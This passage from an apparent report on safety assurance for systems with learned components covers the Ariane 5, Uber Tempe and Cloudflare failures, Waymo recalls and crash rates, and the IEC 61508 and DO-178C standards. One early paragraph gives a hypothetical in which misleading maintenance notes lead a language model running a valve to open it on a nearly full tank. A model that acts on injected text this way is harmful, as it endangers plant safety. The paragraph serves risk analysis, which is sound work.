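Some differences between versions were too large to dismiss in this way. One version of SmolVLA trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded in six of ten attempts, while another that differed only in its seed succeeded in none, even when the researchers repeated the test. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) found that the versions differed mostly in how often the arm started to move at all. With four versions trained on 200 demonstrations, the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts. Their errors on recorded demonstrations kept out of the training data differed by only about 1 percent,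 so a developer who looked only at that test would have considered them equally good.

These experiments show that the weakness exists, but not how common it is, because they used one kind of arm and ten attempts per test. Even the version that started in all ten attempts could have a rate of failure to start as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The same limit applies to a language model that operates a valve. Suppose an engineer writes 100 misleading maintenance notes, and 30 of them cause the model to open the valve on a nearly full tank. One such case shows that the model is unsafe without further protection. But the 30 percent rate applies only to those notes. The model's error rate in the plant also depends on how often anyone writes such a note, and on whether an attacker knows which notes work and so uses only those.

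## What incident investigations found

After a system fails in service, investigators can trace the damage back to the fault and ask whether a proof or more testing would have caught it. Detailed reports make this possible for a rocket with conventional software, a self-driving test car, and a computer network that sent a bad file to a machine-learning model.

### Ariane 5 and a limit that held for Ariane 4

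On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about half a minute into its first flight. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports what an inquiry board chaired by Lions learned from the flight data and from computers found in the debris.

The rocket had two identical navigation units, one active and one spare, which measured its movement and orientation. Before launch, part of their software aligned the measurements with the vertical and with north. The alignment served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This feature came from Ariane 4. If an Ariane 4 countdown stopped in the last few seconds, the continued alignment let the launch team restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets could share software.

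The failure took less than three seconds, counted here from the start of main engine ignition:

- **36.7 seconds:** The alignment software in the spare unit converts a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which holds nothing above 32,767. The number is too large, and the unit's computer shuts down.
- **About 0.05 seconds later:** The active unit, which runs the same software, shuts down for the same reason. It sends diagnostic data, which the main computer treats as flight data.
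- **Over the next two seconds:** The main computer swivels the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that has not occurred.
- **39 seconds:** The rocket is flying at more than 20 degrees to the airflow and breaks apart. This triggers its self-destruct system.

The cause of the Ariane 5 failure resembles the wrong number format in the faulty tank controller. The software used a number format that was large enough for Ariane 4 but too small for Ariane 5, whose horizontal velocity built up five times as fast.

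The developers had known that such conversions could fail. They identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent, reasoning that these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This reasoning was wrong for one of the three, and because the developers had not recorded it in the source code, outside reviewers had little chance of noticing the error.

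Proving that the conversion never overflows requires an upper limit on the number being converted. If the engineers had taken that limit from Ariane 4, the proof would have succeeded and Ariane 5 would still have failed. The right limit depended on Ariane 5's planned trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

The shutdown also followed the specification, which required the processor to stop after any such error. The designers were thinking of random hardware faults, which an identical spare handles well. Lions criticised the view that "software should be considered correct until it is shown to be at fault". A proof that the unit met its specification would have confirmed that the shutdown was correct under that specification, even though it destroyed the rocket. But the proof would also have required somebody to write down the limit as an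 assumption, which engineers preparing for the new rocket could then have checked.

One test using Ariane 5's trajectory would have been enough to expose the fault. Lions concluded that engineers could have done this by putting a unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals. Even a million simulated Ariane 4 launches would have missed the fault, because they would all have stayed below the limit.

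The team simulated complete Ariane 5 flights, but with software models in place of the navigation units. It had planned to include the real units but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because it considered them fully tested already. Lions accepted the technical arguments for this decision but thought it risky to assume that tests of the unit alone, or its record on Ariane 4, had validated it for a different rocket.

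### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software combined data from radar, lidar and cameras, and labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted each object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on the label, such as continuing along its lane for a vehicle.

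The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a marked crossing. It could still predict that they would cross if it kept labelling them as pedestrians, but it never labelled the woman as one.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
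| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between that lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

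At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it recognised an emergency.

The software then delayed braking for one second, as it was designed to do whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very sudden increase in braking. Uber had introduced the delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software checked the hazard again and the operator could take over, but she received no warning. After the delay, the software braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. In Tempe, hard braking could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

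Rough estimates based on the recorded speeds indicate that the failure to predict her path mattered much more than the one-second delay. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from the point of collision. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within its own braking limits, so a correct prediction even then would have come early enough. At 1.2 seconds it was 22 metres away, and if it had braked immediately within the same limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 miles per hour.

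#### What a proof or a test could have found

The NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms and does not explain why the labels kept changing. No verifier could have proved that the car would always recognise a person with a bicycle, because nobody can define what such a person looks like in sensor data.

But the rules that used the labels are easier to specify. Engineers could have required the software to predict that an object may enter the car's lane whenever its measured positions approach the lane, regardless of how the object is labeled. With four possible labels, there are about a million sequences of ten labels, and a computer could check them all for a given movement. Any sequence with frequent label changes would have revealed the problem.

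Someone would have had to think of this requirement first. The developers had designed the software to discard the earlier positions, so a proof that the program followed its design would have succeeded. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design did not consider pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing.

A test with a dummy crossing the road could also have revealed the fault. Uber already used motorised dummies to train its operators for this hazard, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians during test drives. People at the company therefore knew about the danger, but the software's design did not account for it.

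More driving was a poor way to find the fault. Uber's cars had already covered the route, an 11.2-mile loop, about 50,000 times, which is 560,000 miles if every trip was a full loop. By the rule of three, driving that far without a death supports only the claim that the death rate is below one per 187,000 miles. That limit is almost 500 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Even that claim would apply only to cars with human operators, who could prevent a crash when the software failed.

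#### The people and the company

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked up about one second before impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering and prevent the crash.

Her inattention was a predictable risk. Research in aviation and other fields shows that people are poor at monitoring automation, especially when it seldom fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut each car's crew from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The company had no safety division and no manager responsible solely for assessing the risks of road tests. The NTSB considered this poor safety culture a contributing factor, along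 with Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, which may have been influenced by drugs.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. The Volvo system's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so these results may be too favourable. But the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a track, where an ordinary XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed down considerably.

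### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare's network passes traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. About 20 percent of all websites use it, according to Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025). On 18 November 2025, many of those sites showed error pages for about three hours. The outage shows how a learned component can bring down the conventional software around it even when the component itself works. It was an infrastructure failure rather than a safety accident in the usual sense, and the company's accounts mention no injuries.

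Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, an automated program. Its inputs, called features, are about 60 traits of a request. Every five minutes, a database query generated a file listing the features, and Cloudflare sent it to machines across its network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of attack.

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that generated the file looked up columns by table name without specifying a database. Before the change, it returned columns from only one database. Afterward, it also returned columns from the underlying tables in a second database, so the file contained duplicates and roughly doubled in size.

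The program that read the file had reserved memory for at most 200 features. The new file exceeded this limit, and the code that loaded it returned an error. The next instruction assumed that there would be no error, so the program crashed. This program handled the traffic of many customers, not just the bot scores, and their visitors received error pages. (Two copies of 60 features make only 120. Prince writes that the number of rows more than doubled and that the file had over 200 features, but he does not explain the difference.)

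Engineers needed hours to find the cause. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This looked like an attack, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, happened to go down at the same time. By 13:37 the team was confident that the file was the cause. The team stopped distributing new versions at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after an older version had been installed.

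Some customers were still on an older version of the program, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. As a result, customers who blocked bots also blocked real visitors.

#### Data that nobody treated as code

Cloudflare had written the newer program in Rust, a programming language that makes programmers deal with possible errors. They can do so with a command called *unwrap*, which stops the program if an error occurs. Because of this command, a tool could have proved the program free of crashes only if somebody assumed that the file never lists more than 200 features. Neither that proof nor one about the machine-learning model could have justified the assumption, because another system generated the file.

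One test with a file of 201 features would have exposed the problem. Cloudflare released each new software version first to its own employees and then to growing groups of customers, and reversed the release automatically if something went wrong. It acknowledged in *Code Orange* (2025) that it had not applied this procedure to configuration changes such as the feature file, which reached the whole network within seconds. On 5 December, before the company had closed this gap, another instant configuration change caused failures for 28 percent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

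By spring 2026 Cloudflare was releasing most configuration changes in stages. It had also banned *unwrap* outside tests and build scripts, and claimed that its new coding rules would have stopped both outages before the code was ever released. That is plausible for the crash. But without *unwrap*, a programmer still has to choose what the program should do after an error, and the older version shows that a program can keep running and still do harm. The new procedure is to keep using the last good file. (A later section covers such fallbacks.)

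### Where the faults lay

Each fault involved information that passed from one part of a system to another. Ariane 5's developers reused an assumption about velocity that was true only for Ariane 4. Uber's path prediction worked properly only if labels stayed the same, but the part that assigned the labels changed them. Cloudflare's program relied on the size of a file that no one tested the way they would test code. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were also at such boundaries, between the proved and unproved parts of a program.

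In two of the cases, the reaction to an error also did more damage than the error itself. Ariane 5 lost its navigation because of an error in a calculation it no longer needed. Cloudflare's program stopped delivering web pages because it could not score visitors. A specification therefore has to cover what a system does when an input is wrong, and engineers can prove or test that behavior separately.

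Learned components make the boundaries harder to specify. Ariane's engineers could have calculated the largest possible velocity from the planned trajectory, but nobody can calculate which labels a classifier will give to a woman with a bicycle at night. The rules that use those labels therefore have to work for any sequence of them. Learned components may also need fresh data more often than conventional programs need new code. A data file updated every five minutes has 288 new versions a day, and each can cause a failure even if no programmer has touched the software.

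### Hindsight and missing counts

After a failure, it is easy to name the test that would have prevented it. Before Ariane 5's launch, the unprotected number was one of many things that could have gone wrong, and Lions notes that reviewers in such a programme deal successfully with thousands of potential failures. The reports do not show how many other tests the engineers would have needed to run before happening on the right one.

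Simulations of whether newer software would have avoided a crash have the same problem. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. But Uber's developers had improved that software after the crash and knew the scenario. The result is evidence that they had fixed this failure, but it doesn't establish that the car would handle other unusual pedestrians.

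Investigators also choose which cause to put first. The NTSB named a distracted operator as the probable cause, while Lions blamed errors in specification and design, although people and software contributed to both events. A count of causes across many reports therefore partly reflects these choices. Cloudflare investigated its own failure, and its accounts do not fully agree. It later said the outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes, but Prince's timeline shows roughly three hours between the first errors and the main repair.

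Dramatic failures also get much more attention than harmless ones. Ariane 4 flew with the same unprotected conversion, but its trajectory kept the number small, so no inquiry board examined it. Uber's software may have lost track of other pedestrians who reached the pavement safely, and nobody would have written a report about those cases.

Finally, case reports do not give the number of flights, miles or requests needed to calculate a failure rate. The NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018. The woman in Tempe was one of them, but comparing her death with that total does not show whether automated cars were more or less dangerous than human drivers, because automated cars drove far fewer miles. Three selected cases also cannot show what share of failures involve learned components. Estimating the failure rate or this share requires records of whole fleets,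 such as the crash and mileage data for Waymo's robotaxis.

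## What recalls, bug reports and crash rates show

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading robotaxi operator in the United States. It publishes the distance its cars drive without a human driver, and it must report crashes and safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. These records cover thousands of cars over several years.

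### Six recalls

In a recall, a manufacturer formally reports a safety defect and how it plans to fix it. Waymo owns all its robotaxis, so it can carry out a recall by updating their software or restricting where they drive.

| Filed | Problem | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Minor crashes involving obstacles in the road | 1,212 | New software |
| December 2025 | Driving past stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software |
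| Spring 2026 | Driving into flooded roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive, until a final remedy is ready |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software and operating procedures |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving until a remedy is ready |
| November 2026 | Errors where police or other emergency workers direct traffic | 4,488 | New software |

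The vehicle numbers count every car that had the defective software, whether or not it malfunctioned. For the flood recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a single event. On 20 April, an empty robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in.

The car had already recognised the danger, so better detection would not have prevented this. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. These limits were apparently not enough. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

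### How an update led cars past school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars slowed or stopped as required, then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had not caused this problem before, but on 20 August Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and moved the car on to make room. As in the Uber crash, one part of the software relied on information from another part that had changed.

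Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. Their correction prioritized waiting for the bus over clearing its path. After what Waymo called successful validation, the company installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the remedy.

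The correction may still have made each car commit the mistake less often, even if most incidents date from after it. Only eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the end of the installation, but almost a year passed between the installation and the new inquiry. The fleet also grew, and people who had heard about the problem were probably more likely to report it. To measure the correction's effect, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period. But the later incidents show that the correction did not eliminate the behaviour, and NHTSA is still looking for their causes.

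### Closed lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes what happened the following spring:

- **11 and 19 April:** Six cars in Phoenix drive past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has introduced procedures to make the cars better aware of closures.
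- **18 May:** Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between the cones that mark a closed lane and enter freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again.
- **16 June:** Waymo starts to install new software.
- **25 June:** Its cars begin to return to freeways.
- **29 June:** The last of the cars receives the new software.

Waymo said the cars entered the construction zones because they failed to recognise them, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Failing to recognise that a row of cones closes a lane is an error in perception, whereas recognising the closure and still driving between the cones to avoid something else is an error in weighing risks. The new software was meant to correct both, and to slow the car down whenever it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that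 had entered one.

In the autumn the cars entered closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November three cars drove into a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a car on another freeway tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

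On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. A department spokesman called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, The Straits Times). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo pointed out that there had been no injuries or collisions, but it also stopped freeway driving in other states.

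Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. The one for closed lanes still had no software fix. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the other followed a collision at an intersection. A robotaxi had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the software update for this problem on 6 November.

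### What the repeated failures show

A programmer who corrects the number format in the faulty tank controller can prove that the new version works for all 4,096 readings. Waymo's engineers can't list every possible lane closure, because workers may use cones, barrels, signs, parked trucks or a police car, in any arrangement and any light. If the new software handles replays of all 13 events from the spring, it probably handles similar ones too, but the engineers can't prove how different an event can be before the software fails.

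Testing could support a statistical claim. By the rule of three, a car that passes 3,000 varied road closures without entering any probably enters fewer than one in 1,000. But a car that enters a closure can kill a road worker, and at one error per 1,000 closures, a large fleet would still make such errors regularly.

Two rounds of corrections, in April and June, did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes. The June software may still have helped. Waymo extended its freeway service to Austin in September, so its cars may have met more closures in the autumn than in the spring. Without the number of closures the cars passed safely, nobody outside the company can tell whether the error rate rose or fell.

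It is also unclear how much of the trouble came from learned components, because Waymo's recall filings describe the automated driving system as a whole and do not separate trained networks from hand-written rules. Failing to recognise a construction zone is a typical error of a learned component, but a hand-written program can also have the wrong priorities. The recalls are therefore evidence about complete systems that contain learned components.

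### How often the cars crash

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Kind of crash | Difference from human drivers | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
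|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% fewer | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% fewer | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 55 |

These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58 or so for human drivers. A count as small as 3 depends heavily on luck. If the human figure is accurate, the true reduction in these serious crashes could plausibly be from 85 to 99 percent.

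The figure for human drivers is an estimate because people don't report every minor crash to the police. Waymo adjusts the number of injury crashes for a 32 percent gap in reporting, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly three quarters.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American car insurers. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower than that of human drivers.

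To make the comparison fair, the IIHS had to decide which crashes to count, because robotaxi companies must report even trivial contacts that human drivers rarely mention to the police. The researchers read the federal reports and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported. These made up 22 percent of 736 crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. If the same share applied to Waymo's cars alone, counting every report would give them about 5.8 crashes per million miles, more than the human figure. That comparison would be unfair, because the human figure mostly leaves out minor contacts such as scraped bumpers, but it shows how strongly the 68 percent depends on the researchers' judgement. The injury result depends on it less, since people report injuries more consistently than scratches.

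The results also varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent below in Los Angeles and 35 percent below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent above, though the IIHS cautioned that the sample was small. A company therefore cannot assume that its average crash rate will hold in a new city.

Earlier studies also found fewer crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's researchers found 80 percent fewer crashes with reported injuries and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. A later analysis of 56.7 million miles found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

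### Objections to the comparison

Some critics argue that Waymo compares new cars that have expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), they think Waymo's lower accident numbers mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking.

Insurance data weaken this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 percent less frequent than for the overall driving population and 90 percent less frequent than for recent cars with modern driver assistance. If emergency braking explained most of Waymo's advantage, the second figure should have been much lower. However, the study was not fully independent,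 because Waymo worked on it with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that combined statistics can serve as public relations and draw attention away from unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. The 13 intrusions into closed lanes that Waymo described in June support his point, because they add nothing to its crash statistics if they caused no crash. Clubic reports that Waymo's comparison covers only city streets, so it could not have revealed problems on freeways.

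The records also come from a system that kept changing. Waymo's total driverless mileage grew from 170.7 million at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million six months later, so more than a third of those miles were driven in that half-year. The IIHS data end in 2024, before the update that caused the trouble with school buses and before Waymo carried passengers on freeways. An average over several years covers multiple versions of the software and may not include the current one.

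### Do the miles support a claim about deaths?

Clubic reports that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, and the 95 percent reduction combines deaths with serious injuries.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American traffic death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive between 214 and 273 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. Waymo has reached this range, but the rule applies only if nobody died in any crash involving one of its cars, including crashes that other drivers caused. A single death would raise the distance needed to between about 340 and 430 million miles.

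The national rate is also the wrong comparison because it includes high-speed crashes on country roads and freeways, while Waymo's figures come from city streets. A fair test would use the human death rate on the same streets. If that rate is lower than the national rate, the required distance is longer.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to show that it causes 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would need more than 50 years. It may need much less time because its fleet is growing, but the cars will certainly run different software by then.

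The injury data still make it likely that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers on the streets where they drive. Most of the factors that make a crash deadly also make it likely to injure, so a system that avoids 80 percent of injury crashes would need an unusual weakness to match the human death rate. Such a weakness is possible. A car that rarely hits anything in town but sometimes drives at speed into a road crew could have an excellent injury record until the first such crash.

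### Counts without a denominator

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the miles, trips or uses in which a failure could have occurred. Public records often lack this denominator.

Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 while the rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. The total rose because the company had put many more cars on the road. Infobae cites 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal reports, but these include any physical contact with a vehicle, a person or property.

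Even a published rate may combine incidents and miles from different places and years. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million driverless miles, based on a public database. The incidents came from several jurisdictions between 2014 and 2025, while the miles came only from California and covered only four of those years. According to the paper, this rate should not be compared with the human crash rate, partly because the database includes near misses and software faults that no driver would report to the police.

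The IIHS could calculate a rate for Waymo only because the company voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Its competitors do not have to publish theirs, so nobody can compare them with Waymo or with human drivers in the same way. IIHS president David Harkey warned in a statement quoted by Infobae that the current reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data, so it can include every company that files federal reports. But the mix can be misleading. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, 20 of them rear-end collisions, and an automated fleet driving the same distance has half as many rear-end collisions and a tenth as many other crashes. The fleet then has 10 rear-end collisions and 8 other crashes. Rear-end collisions make up 56 percent of its crashes, compared with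 20 percent for human drivers, even though the fleet has fewer of them.

### Who notices, and what gets written down

These records also miss failures that nobody reports. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the first school-bus investigation, cites media reports as the prompt. A car that passes a bus is more likely to be counted if a camera records it than if the road is empty. A company that monitors its fleet closely may also find and report more defects than a careless one, so more recalls do not by themselves indicate a worse product.

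Bug reports have a different bias, toward faults in conventional code. In 2020 Joshua Garcia and others classified bugs in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, by studying the changes developers had made to fix them. Many were ordinary programming mistakes, such as wrongly implemented algorithms and wrong configuration settings. A driving system contains a great deal of conventional code, and verification and conventional testing can still remove many of its faults. But these findings do not show that the learned components are more reliable, because their faults are harder to identify from code changes. A corrected line of code shows what was wrong, but retraining a network that overlooks cyclists at dusk may add only a new file of numbers to the project's history.

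The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised and keeps a separate database of recalls. Researchers can match the two to count how many listed devices have been recalled. This count can't give a failure rate per patient, because the records do not show how many patients each device examined. A scanner with an AI feature may also be recalled because of a cable or a conventional program rather than the AI. Newly authorised devices have had little time to fail, so a rapidly growing list makes the share of recalled devices look low.

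Errors in medicine are also harder to notice than a car driving into a construction zone. If a program misses a tumour on a scan, the patient may learn of the illness a year later, and nobody may check whether the tumour was visible on the earlier scan. A device that often makes such errors could therefore have fewer recalls than one with a battery that overheats.

### Safer on average, dangerous in one place

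An automated fleet can have a low average crash rate and still have a serious defect. Suppose, hypothetically, that human drivers crash 4 times per million miles everywhere, while the fleet crashes once per million miles on ordinary roads but once every 500 miles in construction zones. If 10,000 out of 100 million miles are in construction zones, human drivers would have 400 crashes over the whole distance. The fleet would have about 120, with 100 on ordinary roads and 20 in construction zones. Its overall crash rate would be 70 percent lower than the human rate, even though its rate in construction zones would be 500 times the human rate.

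This fleet has a lower average crash rate and is much safer for passengers who never go near a construction zone, but it is no safer for road workers.

Robotaxis with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they encounter the same cones in a construction zone. For example, seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May, and three more did so together on 5 November. Human drivers also make mistakes in construction zones, but for different reasons, such as being drunk or looking at a phone, and most of the drivers behind them stay in the correct lane. Because robotaxi failures are correlated, a fleet can drive millions of miles without an incident and then have several in one night.

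Shared software also makes it possible to correct or restrict every car at once. Waymo installed its school-bus correction on the whole fleet in 12 days and imposed its first flood restrictions within a day. California's regulator treated the danger as specific to freeways. It banned the cars there but let them continue on city streets, where the evidence that they injure fewer people was collected.

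## Standards and safety cases

California's regulator could judge Waymo's cars by their record on public roads, but regulators of airliners and chemical plants usually have to decide before a system enters service. Nobody can supply three billion hours of testing or a proof that the system is free of faults, so these regulators instead require developers to work out how the system could cause harm and to take the most care over the parts whose failure would do the most damage.

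### From hazards to integrity levels

Developers start with a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways a system could hurt people, look for the causes of each, and estimate how often the harm would occur and how severe it would be. According to the National Academies, they then choose safeguards, write safety requirements, design the system, check it against the requirements, and keep monitoring it in service.

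Suppose the tank holds hot liquid and that one overflow in 20 would injure someone. If the owner and the regulator tolerate one injury in 10,000 years, they can tolerate one overflow in 500 years, or about 2.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety equipment, sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Equipment that acts only on demand: failures per demand | Equipment in frequent or constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
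|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> |

The tank controller acts constantly, so its target falls in SIL 2. The target covers the sensor, the program and the valve together.

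By the rule of three, showing that one tank meets this target would take 1,500 years of operation without an overflow. For the hardware, engineers can use records of how often similar sensors and valves have failed. They have no such records for a new program, and its faults do not come from wear. The same fault produces the same wrong command whenever the same conditions occur. IEC 61508 therefore lists development methods for software instead of requiring a calculated failure rate, and its recommendations become stricter with each level. For software requirements, it makes no recommendation about formal methods at SIL 1, recommends them at SIL 2 and 3, and highly recommends them at SIL 4.

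A safety integrity level (SIL) limits how often a safety function may fail and sets how much care its programmers must take. Only expert judgement connects the two, so a team that follows every method for SIL 4 has not, by doing so, shown that its program fails less than once in 100 million hours.

### DO-178C and the four-line program

Makers of airliner software follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard accepted by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Engineers first determine the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. They then assign the software a level, from A if a failure could cause a catastrophic accident to E if it would have no effect on safety. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for Level A and 26 for Level D. Someone other than the developer must check that many of the Level A objectives have been met.

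Suppose the four-line program controlled the filling of an aircraft's fuel tank, and an error could cause a crash. Its developers would have to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. The requirement "command CLOSE from 2,000 millimetres upwards" would trace to the second and third lines. If a fifth line opened the valve at midnight, reviewers would find no requirement for it and could ask why it was there.

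The developers also derive tests from the requirements and record which parts of the code the tests run. At Level C, the tests have to run every statement. At Level A, they have to achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose that the program also closes the valve when an operator presses a stop button. Three tests are then enough:

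- The level is low and nobody presses the button, so the valve opens.
- The level is high and nobody presses the button, so the valve closes.
- The level is low and somebody presses the button, so the valve closes.

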